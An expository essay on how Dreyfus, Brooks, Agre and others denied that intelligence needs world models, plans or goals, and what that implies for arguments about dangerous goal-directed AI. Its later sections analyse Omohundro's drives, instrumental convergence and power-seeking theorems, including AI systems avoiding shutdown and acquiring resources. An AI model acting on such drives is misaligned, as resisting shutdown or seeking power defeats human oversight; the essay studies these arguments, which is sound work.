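# What anti-representationalist critics of AI got right and wrong, and what it means for arguments about dangerous goal-directed AI

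## Background: programmed models, trained networks and their critics

Anti-representationalism is the view that intelligent behaviour does not generally rest on an inner picture of the world that a mind or machine consults before it acts. Philosophers used this view to criticise the artificial intelligence (AI) programs of the 1960s. In the 1980s a few engineers adopted it and built robots and game-playing programs without the inner machinery that most of their colleagues thought necessary. The dispute bears on newer arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, because many people who make those arguments describe the dangerous system as having a model of the world, a way of making plans and a goal.

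In this debate, a representation is an inner state that stands for something and that the system uses to stand for that thing. A dent in a robot's casing carries information about a wall the robot hit, but it doesn't represent the wall unless the robot uses it to stand for the wall.

### Shakey, a robot with a map and a plan

From the 1950s to the 1980s, most AI was symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote down explicit facts and rules and the computer applied the rules to the facts. According to *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey 2001), this approach assumed that intelligence is information processing, and that a system must represent information internally in order to process it. It also assumed that these representations are symbols, which, like the word "dog", look nothing like what they stand for, and that formal rules turn symbols into other symbols based only on their form. Allen Newell and Herbert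 Simon, two founders of the field, made this a hypothesis about minds as well as computers. As quoted in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus 1988), the hypothesis says that a physical system that manipulates symbols has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

The robot Shakey applied these ideas in a physical machine. The Stanford Research Institute in California worked on it from 1966 to 1972, and *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the main technical reports. Shakey was a motorised rack of electronics with a television camera, a range-finder and whisker-like touch sensors, and a large computer controlled it by radio. Its engineers described a "model" of the rooms it moved through as the heart of its software. In the second version, completed in 1971, this model was a list of statements in formal logic. One statement gave the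 robot's coordinates in feet, another placed a certain box in a certain room, and others listed the doorways that were clear. *Research and Applications Artificial Intelligence*, by Raphael, Duda and colleagues, prints the starting list for one set of experiments, which has 170 statements, a large number for a problem-solving program of the time. Each statement was an explicit representation, meaning a separate, readable item that other parts of the system could look up.

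Shakey also had a planner, a process that compares possible courses of action by their predicted results before acting. The planner, a program named STRIPS, described each action by the conditions that must hold beforehand, the statements that the action makes false and the statements that it makes true. For example, before Shakey could go through a door, it had to be next to the door, and the door had to be clear on both sides. Going through the door made the statement placing the robot in the old room false and a statement placing it in the new room true. Given a goal, STRIPS worked out a plan before Shakey moved. It looked for an action that would make the goal statement true, treated any unmet condition of that action as a further goal, and continued until it had a chain of actions that began from the current state of the model.

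Raphael and colleagues describe a task in which an experimenter types an instruction to use box 2 to block a particular door. A language program turns the English into a formula, which becomes the goal. STRIPS produces a five-step plan: go to the first door, pass through it into a room whose contents the model lists as unknown, go to the next door, pass through that, and push the box into place. A separate program carries out the steps and checks the model after each one. Halfway through, the experimenters put an extra box in front of the second door. The robot's camera routine finds the box, works out its size and position, names it "box 3" and adds it to the model, along with a statement that the door is blocked. The next step no longer applies, so the program that supervises the plan looks for another version of the plan that does, and finds a route through a third room. The 1971 report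 describes this as the result the team expected. Nilsson adds that the team later ran the experiments and filmed them.

Researchers today use "world model" more narrowly than Shakey's builders did. They mean something in a system that predicts how the environment will change, including in response to the system's own actions. By that standard, Shakey's list of statements was only half a world model, because it described only the current state of the environment. The other half was in the planner's descriptions of what each action would change.

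Shakey did recover from surprises, but its builders had prepared its world with great care. They painted the blocks so that the edges would show up on a poor camera, chose floor tiles without visible markings and arranged the lighting to remove most shadows. Even so, the robot was very slow. In *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum guessed that it never covered a full kilometre in its working life. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks called Shakey's way of working the sense-model-plan-act framework and located the trouble in the first two steps. Perceiving the surroundings and building the model used much of the computing time, while planning took relatively little. He also noted that Shakey's world hardly changed. In some experiments a person secretly moved a block, but usually only once in a run of many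 hours.

### Networks that people train instead of programming

Shakey's engineers chose every predicate in the model and wrote every action description by hand. Connectionism, the rival approach that led to today's deep learning, trains networks of simple units by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. It is as old as symbolic AI. Dreyfus and Dreyfus recount that Frank Rosenblatt had built a network that sorted patterns, the perceptron, by 1956, and that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical attack on such machines in 1969. Minsky and Papert proved that a network with only one layer cannot do certain simple tasks, such as telling whether an odd or even number of points is lit, without an impractically large number of parts. Their theorems did not cover networks with more layers, but funding for connectionism still collapsed and revived only in the 1980s.

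A unit in such a network receives numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b),$$

where $f$ is a fixed non-linear function and $b$ is an adjustable offset. Some units take in the input, for instance the brightness of each point in a photograph. Others give the output, say the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Between them lie the hidden units, which do neither.

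Training begins with random weights, so the first answers are worthless. For each photograph a program compares the network's answer with the correct label and expresses the error as a single number, the loss $L$. A procedure called back-propagation then works backwards from the output and calculates, for every weight in the network, how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the loss. Each weight moves a little in the helpful direction:

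$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

with $\eta$ setting the size of the step. Repeated over a very large number of examples, these small corrections can produce a network that also does well on photographs that were not in the training set.

Nobody in this process writes down what a cat looks like or decides what the hidden units will respond to. Dreyfus and Dreyfus observed that hidden units may match features a human would recognise, but need not. It is therefore harder to say what a trained network represents than it was with Shakey, whose engineers could print out the list. Researchers can often recover information from a network's activity even though no separate item holds it. This is implicit representation, which is weaker than representation in the full sense because the network might not use the information.

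Labelled examples suit tasks with a known right answer. Reinforcement learning is for cases where a system must act and nobody can say which action was correct, only how well things went. The system receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number called the reward, over and over. In a video game the observation might be the screen, the action a move of the joystick and the reward the points scored. The thing that training shapes is a policy, the rule that maps what the system has observed to what it does next. Training tries to find a policy with a high expected total reward,

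$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \right],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. One common method simply lets the policy try things: actions that led to more reward than usual become more probable, and actions that led to less become rarer.

Such a system may have no planner. A model-free agent learns to act well without being given a predictive model of its environment or explicitly trained to build one. Whether it learns such a model anyway is disputed. The reward, too, is primarily part of the training setup. A trained policy can keep choosing actions without receiving any reward, so we can't infer the system's goal, if it has one, from the reward.

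### From predicting text to acting

A language model is a large network trained on text. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. The loss for each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next, so the loss is near zero when $p$ is close to 1 and large when $p$ is close to 0. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text.

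After this stage, a network continues whatever text it receives, which makes it an unreliable assistant. Developers therefore train it further, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. The rewards come from people's judgements of its answers, from other models, or from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests.

Turning a language model into an agent takes little extra software. An ordinary program gives the model a written task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. The policy is the language model together with the loop, and its observations are the text accumulated so far.

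Unlike Shakey, these agents were given no list of statements about the world by their developers, and no counterpart to STRIPS. But the task is written in plain English, and agents often write out a plan before they start, so the text contains what a reader would call a goal and a plan. It is much less obvious whether these serve the same function as Shakey's goal formula and planner.

### The critics

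Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher at MIT in the early 1960s when, according to Brey, his students told him that the computer had made his theories of knowledge and perception obsolete. He responded with "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a report he wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1964, and then with the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He drew on the phenomenologists Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, whose school of philosophy starts from people's own experience of the world, and argued that intuitive skill comes before rules and theories.

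Brooks, an engineer, built mobile robots from the mid-1980s onward. Their behaviour came from simple components interacting with the world. He thought complete inner models were impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action.

Philip Agre and David Chapman were also at MIT. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman recalls that he and several other researchers independently concluded in 1985 that activity does not require plans. Agre and Chapman (1987) argued for this in *Pengi* with a program that played a video game. Spector describes the game in *Situated Activity*: bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks, and either side can kick the blocks. The program played as if it were planning, but it had no explicit model of the world. Agre and Chapman readily granted, though, that people often make plans and follow them.

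The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published *The Embodied Mind* in 1991. The book launched enactivism, the view that cognition is a living being's activity of making sense of its surroundings rather than building inner pictures of them.

### The question

Even if these critics were right about how intelligence works, the danger that people describe in terms of models, plans and goals might remain. It would disappear if the arguments for it required a system built roughly like Shakey and no capable system were built that way, but the arguments may require less. Behaviour is goal-directed, in the sense relevant here, when it keeps bringing about a certain outcome by different routes as circumstances change. This definition doesn't require any particular inner parts. Shakey's detour round the unexpected box was goal-directed, and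 a machine with no map or planner could conceivably have made the same detour. Whether the critics' views weaken the arguments for danger therefore depends largely on what exactly each critic denied, what each argument assumes, and what is inside the systems that people have since trained.

Those systems have changed quickly. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI, with contributions from over 100 experts. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the findings, progress had been greatest in mathematics, programming, the natural sciences and autonomous operation, and it increasingly came from refining models after their initial training. The same models still failed at some easy tasks, such as counting objects. As of December 2026, the leading language-model agents, working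 alone or in large groups, handle many programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer, and AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

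## Five claims the critics made

It is easy to read the critics as one school with one thesis. They made at least five claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another:

1. Nobody can write down everyday understanding as facts and rules.
2. Intelligent action needs no central model of the world.
3. It needs no explicit plans or goals.
4. Human-like intelligence needs a human-like body and human-like needs.
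5. Only a living, self-maintaining being has purposes of its own.

### Who held them, and how strongly

Claim 1 is mainly Dreyfus's, and he held it with little qualification. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, recalled that Minsky, then head of MIT's AI laboratory, expected a few million facts about objects and their functions to give a computer common sense. Dreyfus thought storing the facts was easier than finding the ones that matter in a given situation. If a program finds them by consulting more stored descriptions, it needs a way to choose among those too, which starts a regress. He used Heidegger's example of a hammer. A programmer can record that a hammer is for hammering, but the record leaves out nails, the things people build and the skill of using the tool. Dreyfus concluded that the approach itself was wrong and that adding facts would not fix it.

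Claim 2 had more supporters, but they meant different things by it. Dreyfus was writing about people when he said in *What Computers Can't Do* that the meaningful objects around us "are not a model of the world stored in our mind or brain" but the world itself. Brooks was writing about machines, at least at first. His 1991 essay "Intelligence Without Representation" separates a conclusion, C, from a hypothesis, H. According to C, explicit representations and models get in the way at very simple levels of intelligence, and a robot does better to use the world as its own model. According to H, representation is the wrong unit to work with when building the bulkiest parts of an intelligent system. Brooks based C on experience with a few robots, whereas H was a conjecture about systems that nobody had yet built, and it allowed for exceptions because it covered only the "bulkiest" parts.

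Brooks meant the bet seriously, though some colleagues suspected that he was exaggerating to win converts and that he privately expected to need a hybrid of old and new methods. He denied this in *Intelligence Without Reason*. He thought his approach could grow to "cover the whole story", including human intelligence, but called that an empirical question. Dreyfus considered the robots an important advance but rejected the extrapolation. His brother joked that such reasoning would count the first monkey to climb a tree as progress towards a moon flight. The robots responded to a small, fixed set of features, much as ants do, and Dreyfus saw no reason to place human intelligence further along the same line.

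The critics held stronger and weaker versions of claim 3. Chapman held one of the strongest, that activity does not require plans and that plans are not "necessarily useful" either. His collaborator Agre was more careful, and Brooks extended the claim from plans to goals.

Brooks and Dreyfus accepted very different versions of claim 4. Brooks insisted on a body for two reasons. A physical robot has to cope with real sensors and real accidents, which a simulation can leave out. He also thought that inner symbols get their meaning only through contact with the world. Neither reason requires a *human* body, and his own robots had wheels or six legs. Dreyfus suggested that people respond to a world already organised by their needs, interests and bodily capacities, which is a much harder condition for a machine to meet. Brooks recounts that Alan Turing had already thought, in a 1948 paper, that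 a machine would need a body to learn languages, and had recommended games and code-breaking as more practical starting points.

Claim 5 belongs to enactivism. Thompson developed it at length in *Mind in Life* (2007), starting from the fact that an organism must keep rebuilding itself to survive. Brooks's programme does not depend on this claim, since he expected to build truly intelligent systems out of microprocessors and motors.

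### Four senses of "representation"

Claim 2 is particularly hard to assess because people arguing about it use "representation" in at least four senses. Suppose a cleaning robot works on a floor with a staircase at one end.

- **A symbol.** The robot's program contains a statement that there are stairs at certain coordinates, and it applies rules to that statement.
- **A central map.** The robot stores a grid of the floor with the stairs marked on it. The steering, cleaning and recharging routines all consult the same grid, which need not contain any words or logic.
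- **Information an observer can decode.** The motors draw slightly more current on the worn boards near the stairs. An engineer with a recording of the current could work out when the robot was close to them, but no part of the robot responds to the difference.
- **A state the system itself uses.** A sensor under the robot points at the floor. Its voltage drops when the floor disappears, and the drop in voltage stops the wheels.

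The voltage from the downward-facing sensor is a representation in the full sense because the braking circuit uses it as a stand-in for the edge of the stairs, though it involves no symbol or map. The motor current is only an implicit representation. Shakey used its list of statements, which was both a set of symbols and a central map. That may be why people who had Shakey in mind saw little need to distinguish the senses of "representation".

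| Claim | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyday understanding is not facts and rules | Symbols, as the form that everyday knowledge takes | Inner states that nobody wrote down, including ones the system uses |
| 2. No central world model | The need for a central map | Partial or short-lived states that the system uses |
| 3. No explicit plans or goals | The need for a symbol or other separate item standing for future actions or outcomes | Behaviour in which an observer can find a goal |
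| 4. A human-like body | None of the four as such, only the idea that a bodiless system's states could give it human-like understanding | All four, in a suitable body |
| 5. Only living things have purposes | None of the four | All four, in a machine with no purposes of its own |

Two critics went further than the claims in the table. Dreyfus held that what a person learns through experience "is not represented at all". In his example, a city simply looks different to someone who has learned to find their way around it. So he rejected even states that the system uses, in the case of practised skill. The philosopher Tim van Gelder rejected them for cognition in general, using a steam engine as his example.

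### Allen, a robot with layers and no shared map

Brooks first tried his method, the subsumption architecture, on a robot called Allen. A programmer builds and tests one complete, working layer of behaviour, then adds another on top. Brooks (1985) explains in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* that a higher layer can suppress the outputs of a lower one, but the lower layer keeps running. Each layer consists of small machines that pass numbers to one another, often just 8 or 16 bits at a time.

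The bottom layer keeps the robot from hitting things. About once a second a ring of sonar sensors measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. One small machine treats every echo as if it came from an object that pushes the robot away, with a force that weakens with the square of the distance:

$$\mathbf{F} = -\sum_i \frac{\mathbf{u}_i}{d_i^{\,2}}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th echo, and $\mathbf{u}_i$ is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the robot towards it. With a wall one metre ahead and a chair two metres to the left, the push is 1 unit backwards and a quarter of a unit to the right. If the total push is large enough, the robot turns that way and drives off. A separate machine stops the robot when something is directly in front of it. If a person walks up to Allen, it retreats, although nothing in it identifies the person or records where the person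 was.

The second layer makes the robot wander. About every ten seconds, it generates a new heading and adds this to the sonar forces as an attraction, so obstacles still deflect the robot. The third layer makes the robot explore by finding a distant place that seems reachable and directing the robot there.

No part of this system maintains a map for the other parts to consult. Brooks called each round of sonar readings a map, but the next round replaces it. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, finds "a clear sense" in which such a system doesn't represent its environment, in that it contains no modelling of the world. This is right about a central map but less clearly right about the states the system uses, because the robot steers by the summed force, which stands in for the obstacles nearby.

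The third layer is more awkward for Brooks, because his diagram of it contains a component named "pathplan", which receives the direction and distance of the chosen place. The lower layers keep pushing the robot off course, so another component adds up the robot's actual movements, and pathplan uses the running total to correct the heading until the robot arrives.

Despite its name, pathplan doesn't plan as STRIPS did, by comparing possible routes by their predicted results. It works more like a person who walks towards a church tower and turns back to it after every detour. But it does store a destination and compare it with an estimate of the robot's position. Both are inner states that represent something and that the robot uses. Allen therefore supports C, in that it got around a room with people in it without a central map, but it doesn't show that a machine can head for a chosen place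 without representing that place.

Brooks had not set out to show that either. His 1985 memo describes a control system for a robot that would wander the laboratory's offices "building maps of its surroundings".

### What Brooks said about goals

Readers often took Brooks to reject representation altogether, but in *Intelligence Without Reason* he called that criticism invalid. He wrote that a robot could have "partial models of the world" and pointed out that his earlier essay had already allowed each layer to extract the aspects of the world relevant to it. But he also wrote, "I reject explicit representations of goals within the machine."

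The best support for that sentence is a robot named Herbert, which Brooks describes in the same paper. Herbert wandered through offices, picked up drink cans and brought them back to its starting point. Its designer, Jonathan Connell, allowed it no memory longer than three seconds and no internal messages between its behaviours. After the laser guided Herbert to a can, the arm's controller detected that the wheels had stopped and started the reach, without any signal from the laser system. The hand closed whenever something broke a light beam between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can. To find its way home, Herbert followed rules such as "turn left after going south through a door", with separate sets for an open and a closed hand. It picked up cans more than a hundred times, but did the whole job only in one final demonstration.

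Herbert kept reaching the same outcome from different starting points and on differently cluttered desks, so its behaviour was goal-directed, at least within the offices its rules were written for. Nothing inside the robot represented "can returned". Brooks noted that observers tended to credit the robot with planning and map-building that it did not do. But the result generalises little, because Connell had the goal in mind and chose rules that would achieve it in that building. Herbert could not work out new rules for a different job.

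For jobs that vary, the laboratory built a robot that made maps. Maja Matarić's Toto gave each landmark it came across its own small subnetwork, linked to those of neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto to a landmark, a higher layer "excited" that landmark's subnetwork. The excitation spread from link to link, adding up distances, and when it reached the subnetwork for the robot's current position, it indicated the direction of the shortest path. If two landmarks were excited at once, the robot went to the nearer one.

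Brooks concluded from Toto that such systems can make predictions, form plans of a kind and have goals, all without central, symbolic or "manipulable" representations. This is hard to reconcile with his rejection of explicit goals. An excited subnetwork in Toto is a separate inner state that stands for a place the robot is to reach, and the rest of the machine acts on it. Judging by what his laboratory built, Brooks was rejecting goals written as symbolic statements for a central program to read. That is reasonable for an engineer, but it is a much narrower claim than his sentence suggests.

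In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, an early reply to Brooks, Kirsh (1991) granted that "a startling amount" of intelligent activity can go on without reasoning or thought, but argued that theories of perception, learning and control all need representations. Toto, which had to learn its way around, lends his argument some support.

### Pengi and the bee that is chasing me now

Pengi, a program that controlled a penguin in a video game, shows another way to do without a central map. It used what Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, called deictic representations, which pick out a thing by its relation to the agent and its part in what the agent is doing. One was "the-bee-I-am-attacking", and another, in Brooks's retelling, was "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me-now". If a different bee takes over the chase, the same representation applies to the new bee, so the program can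 respond to it in the same ways. A conventional program would have given each object a permanent name, such as BEE-34, and kept a list of where everything was.

As a result, the machinery could be very simple. Pengi's central system consisted of logic gates and wires, with no memory from one moment to the next. A separate visual system had a little memory: markers that it could place on objects and move around the screen.

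Agre's best example is a trick with two ice cubes. When no cube is in line with a bee, the penguin kicks one cube so that it slides until it stops against another, in line with the bee. The penguin then goes behind the first cube and kicks it at the bee. A conventional planner would store both kicks as steps in a plan and make the second because it came next. Pengi stored no steps and made the second kick because a cube was in line with a bee, so it would have made the same kick if the cube had got there by accident. It dropped what it was doing when a better opportunity came up. Agre reported that Pengi played slightly better than he did and won from time to time.

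Pengi represents a good deal. Its tokens stand for bees and cubes, and it acts on them, so it lacks only a central map and symbols in Newell and Simon's sense. It also makes small predictions. To find where a sliding cube will stop, its visual system traces the cube's path and puts a marker on the first thing in the way. This looks ahead one step, using the screen in place of a stored model. The method depends on the whole board always being in view, a limitation Agre pointed out.

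Dreyfus had a different objection to Pengi. Its programmers had decided in advance what could matter in the game and how the program should respond to each situation, and the program learned nothing. He thought that Agre, like Brooks, had avoided the problem of relevance without solving it. Agre did not claim to have solved it. He and Chapman chose the categories themselves, and he wrote that this was hard only because the game was hard to understand.

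Agre was arguing against a theory of plans that the psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram put forward in 1960. They held that all organised activity comes from executing "Plans", which they compared to computer programs. Agre replied, drawing on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, that a plan is only "one resource among many" for deciding what to do next. A recipe, for example, helps a cook without specifying every movement. Agre's version of claim 3 therefore allows for a machine that writes itself a plan, reads it and departs from it. Strictly speaking, Chapman's wording does too, since a thing can be useful without being necessarily useful.

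### The Watt governor

Agre kept representation but changed its form, whereas van Gelder wanted to do without it. In 1995, van Gelder proposed James Watt's steam engine governor as a better model for the mind than the digital computer.

A steam engine speeds up when its load drops and slows down when the load grows. *Representing Time of Day* (Bechtel, 2011) explains how the governor counteracts this. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the steam valve, and the engine slows. When the engine slows too much, the arms fall and the valve opens again.

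If $\varphi$ is the angle of the arms and $\omega$ the speed of the engine, the arms obey

$$\frac{d^2\varphi}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\varphi\,\sin\varphi - \frac{g}{l}\sin\varphi - r\frac{d\varphi}{dt}.$$

The first term is the outward effect of the rotation, with $n$ for the gearing. The second is the pull of gravity $g$ on arms of length $l$, and the third is friction at the hinges. A second equation describes how the angle affects the engine's speed through the valve. Van Gelder argued that "representation" is the wrong word for the relation between angle and speed, because each keeps changing the other, with no separate steps of measuring, calculating and adjusting. He defined representation broadly, as any state which "stands in for some further state of affairs" and thereby enables the system to behave appropriately. In his view, the equations explain everything the governor does,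 and saying that the arms represent the speed adds nothing.

Bechtel's reply begins from the question why Watt put the arms there at all. The valve has no other access to the engine's speed. The arms convert speed into an angle, which a linkage can act on, so the angle stands in for the speed and the valve uses it. The philosopher Anthony Chemero accepted that this might count as representation but doubted that the label did any explanatory work beyond the equations. Bechtel answered with a calculation by Nielsen, who solved the equation for the speed:

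$$\omega^2 = \frac{\dfrac{d^2\varphi}{dt^2} + \dfrac{g}{l}\sin\varphi + r\dfrac{d\varphi}{dt}}{n^2\cos\varphi\,\sin\varphi}.$$

The calculation was also meant to answer van Gelder's objection that the angle of the arms always lags a little behind the speed and so at best misrepresents it. The speed can be calculated exactly, without the lag, from the angle and how fast the arms are moving and accelerating.

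This proves less than Bechtel wanted. An observer who measures all three quantities can decode the exact speed, but the linkage sets the valve by the angle, so the governor uses an approximate and slightly late indication of speed. That is still enough for Bechtel's main point, because a gauge doesn't have to be accurate to represent speed. The governor has a representation in the fourth sense of the word and by van Gelder's own definition.

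Bechtel wins this dispute with a standard for representation so low that the float in a toilet cistern would also meet it. His argument doesn't show that the governor contains a map, makes predictions or chooses between alternatives. He and van Gelder also have no reason to disagree about its goal. The governor holds the engine near a certain speed, but no part of it stores that speed as a target. The speed depends on the gearing, the length of the arms and how the linkage meets the valve, so an engineer has to alter the hardware to change it.

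### How to score the claims

Most of these arguments move freely between people and machines, but each claim has to be tested against the kind of thing it describes. Dreyfus's claim that skilled people don't consult an inner model is about human minds, so a chess program that consults one doesn't refute it. Likewise, Herbert's lack of a map is no evidence that people lack one. For evidence about people, Brooks cites patients with brain damage who fail at simple deliberate tasks with their fingers but can still thread a needle or play the piano. He infers that human control runs through several parallel channels. This is good evidence against a single central controller, but each channel could still use a model of the world.

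One intelligent machine that lacks a certain part is enough to refute the claim that intelligence needs that part, but the claim that intelligence does *not* need it is much harder to refute, because a machine that has the part might have managed without it. Brooks recognized this when he wrote that "we cannot make assumptions of necessity under either approach" and that the most anyone could show for the time being was that some design is sufficient. Finding a world model inside one trained network would therefore not refute claim 2. If researchers kept finding such models in networks that nobody had told to build them, and disrupting the models consistently hurt performance, claim 2 might still hold as a claim about what is possible, but it would be a poor guide to the systems people build.

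Claim 1 should be tested against a program whose common sense comes from facts and rules that people wrote. A network that learns common sense from examples is not a counterexample, whatever else it may show about Dreyfus's pessimism. A machine with human-like intelligence and no body would refute claim 4, but whether a machine qualifies depends heavily on what counts as human-like. It would be unfair to Dreyfus to set a low standard, and unfair to his opponents to raise it each time a machine meets it. No performance by a machine can refute claim 5. Even if a machine pursued an outcome with great skill for years, Thompson could consistently say that the purpose belonged to the people who built it.

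## What the arguments for AI risk assume about a system

Writers who warn about AI differ widely in how they picture the dangerous system. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as a threat to humanity's existence and found that they mostly describe the technology in human-like and speculative terms. Some papers tie the loss of control to machine consciousness, and one expects AI to develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. The best-known arguments require only some combination of a world model, a planner, a utility function (a single scale that ranks all outcomes) and certain behaviour, though the combination varies a good deal from one argument to another.

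### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that certain "drives" would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless someone counteracts it, which need not involve any feeling. He started from a system that seeks goals and argued that it will tend to model its own operation and improve itself. It will then want to clarify its goals, and will end up representing them as a utility function. In a talk, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagined a chess program whose owners also want it to play checkers. Before each action, the program has to weigh one game against the other, and a utility function gives it a common scale.

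The utility function is therefore a conclusion of Omohundro's argument, not a premise. But the premises require more than "any design" suggests. The system needs goals it can inspect, a model of itself, and a way to compare possible changes to itself by their predicted results. The can-collecting robot Herbert had none of these, and even a far more reliable Herbert would have had no drive to improve itself. Omohundro could fairly reply that Herbert was not advanced, but then his prediction depends on whether advanced systems will have these parts.

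### Useful means and pursued means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea of instrumental convergence its standard form in 2012. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The usual candidates are survival, resources, information and protection of the agent's final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) suggests that most or all of them are forms of power.

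In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's sentence, the second inferred from the first. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things are useful for most goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

Goal Realization assumes nothing about the inside of any system. Watt's governor can regulate a steam engine only while it is bolted to the engine, so staying bolted on is useful for the outcome it produces, but the governor does nothing to stay there. Goal Pursuit requires something that connects the means to the end. The system might choose the means because it predicts that they will lead to the end, which takes a world model and a planner. Or training might have made the connection. A network that earned more reward whenever it hoarded fuel may go on hoarding fuel without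 predicting anything.

These two mechanisms can produce different behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A planner can find a means that never came up in training, as long as its predictions remain accurate there, whereas a trained habit carries over only as far as the network processes the new situation like the old ones. Bostrom's formulation is compatible with either mechanism. The familiar scenario in which a machine outwits its makers with a strategy nobody thought of requires a planner, or habits that generalise remarkably well.

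### Four end states

A small example shows why power looks useful for most goals. Suppose a system can go left or right. Left leads to a single end state, A, in which the system is off for good. Right leads to a junction, from which the system can go on to B, C or D. Now rank the four end states at random, with no ties. There are $4! = 24$ possible rankings, and A comes first in $3! = 6$ of them. The best end state therefore lies on the right with probability

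$$\frac{24-6}{24} = \frac{3}{4}.$$

With $n$ end states on the right, the figure is $n/(n+1)$, so 99 of them would make it 99 per cent. The figure is high because the other end states outnumber shutdown, not because anything here makes shutdown bad in itself.

We can calculate where the best state lies, but to conclude that the system will go right, we also have to assume that its choices follow the ranking and that it has correct foresight. A system that can't tell where the two choices lead can only guess, and a fair guess takes it right half the time. The system must also be able to choose among B, C and D after going right. Suppose instead that chance picks among them, and that the value of each of the four states is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The system should then go right only if the average of B, C and D is higher than A, which happens exactly half the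 time, so the whole advantage of going right comes from being able to choose again later.

The example doesn't specify how the system stores its ranking. It might use a table of four numbers, a list of preferences between pairs of end states, or connection strengths in which no separate item stands for any end state. It might also have no ranking at all, only a dial with four settings, each wired to a fixed route to one end state. If someone sets the dial at random, the machine goes right three times in four. The dial works without foresight because the person who wired it planned the routes in advance.

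### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved theorems using this kind of counting. They worked with Markov decision processes, which have a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads from each state. A reward function $R$ gives every state a number. An optimal policy maximizes expected total reward, with future rewards discounted by $\gamma$.

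They defined the power of a state $s$ as the reward that an optimal policy could collect from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best expected total from $s$ under the reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't affect that reward, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the rewards in the four-state example are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

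Their main results don't depend on that choice of random numbers. Going right "tends" to be optimal if, for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling its rewards among the states favour right as favour left. The proof assumes that the futures on the right include a relabelled copy of the futures on the left. Swapping the labels then turns every reward function that favours left into a different one that favours right, so the shuffles that favour left can never outnumber those that favour right. In the example, swapping A with B turns each ranking headed by A into one headed by B, and the same goes for C and D.

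Programmers often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues proved that, for agents that maximise average reward over the long run, most reward functions then favour avoiding shutdown if the agent could settle in several other states instead. In Pac-Man, if a ghost waits on the left, going left leads to one final screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible outcomes. Most ways of rewarding those outcomes favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

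These theorems assume very little about what is inside the agent. In a finite environment, an optimal policy can be a lookup table with one action for each state, and no entry in the table represents an outcome. The reward function is part of the mathematical description and need not be stored in the machine. The theorems do require optimal behaviour, which is a strong assumption. Turner and colleagues granted that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the situation. They still expected their main conclusions to hold.

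*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It covers any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function, a reward function or a bare number. The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if some fixed shuffle turns every setting that selects death into one that selects survival. If $n$ shuffles do this and never produce the same result twice, then at least $n$ times as many settings select survival as select death. One example in the paper takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks death on 1 and survival otherwise. Much like the dial, it has no ranking and makes no predictions. A procedure that always picks death is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

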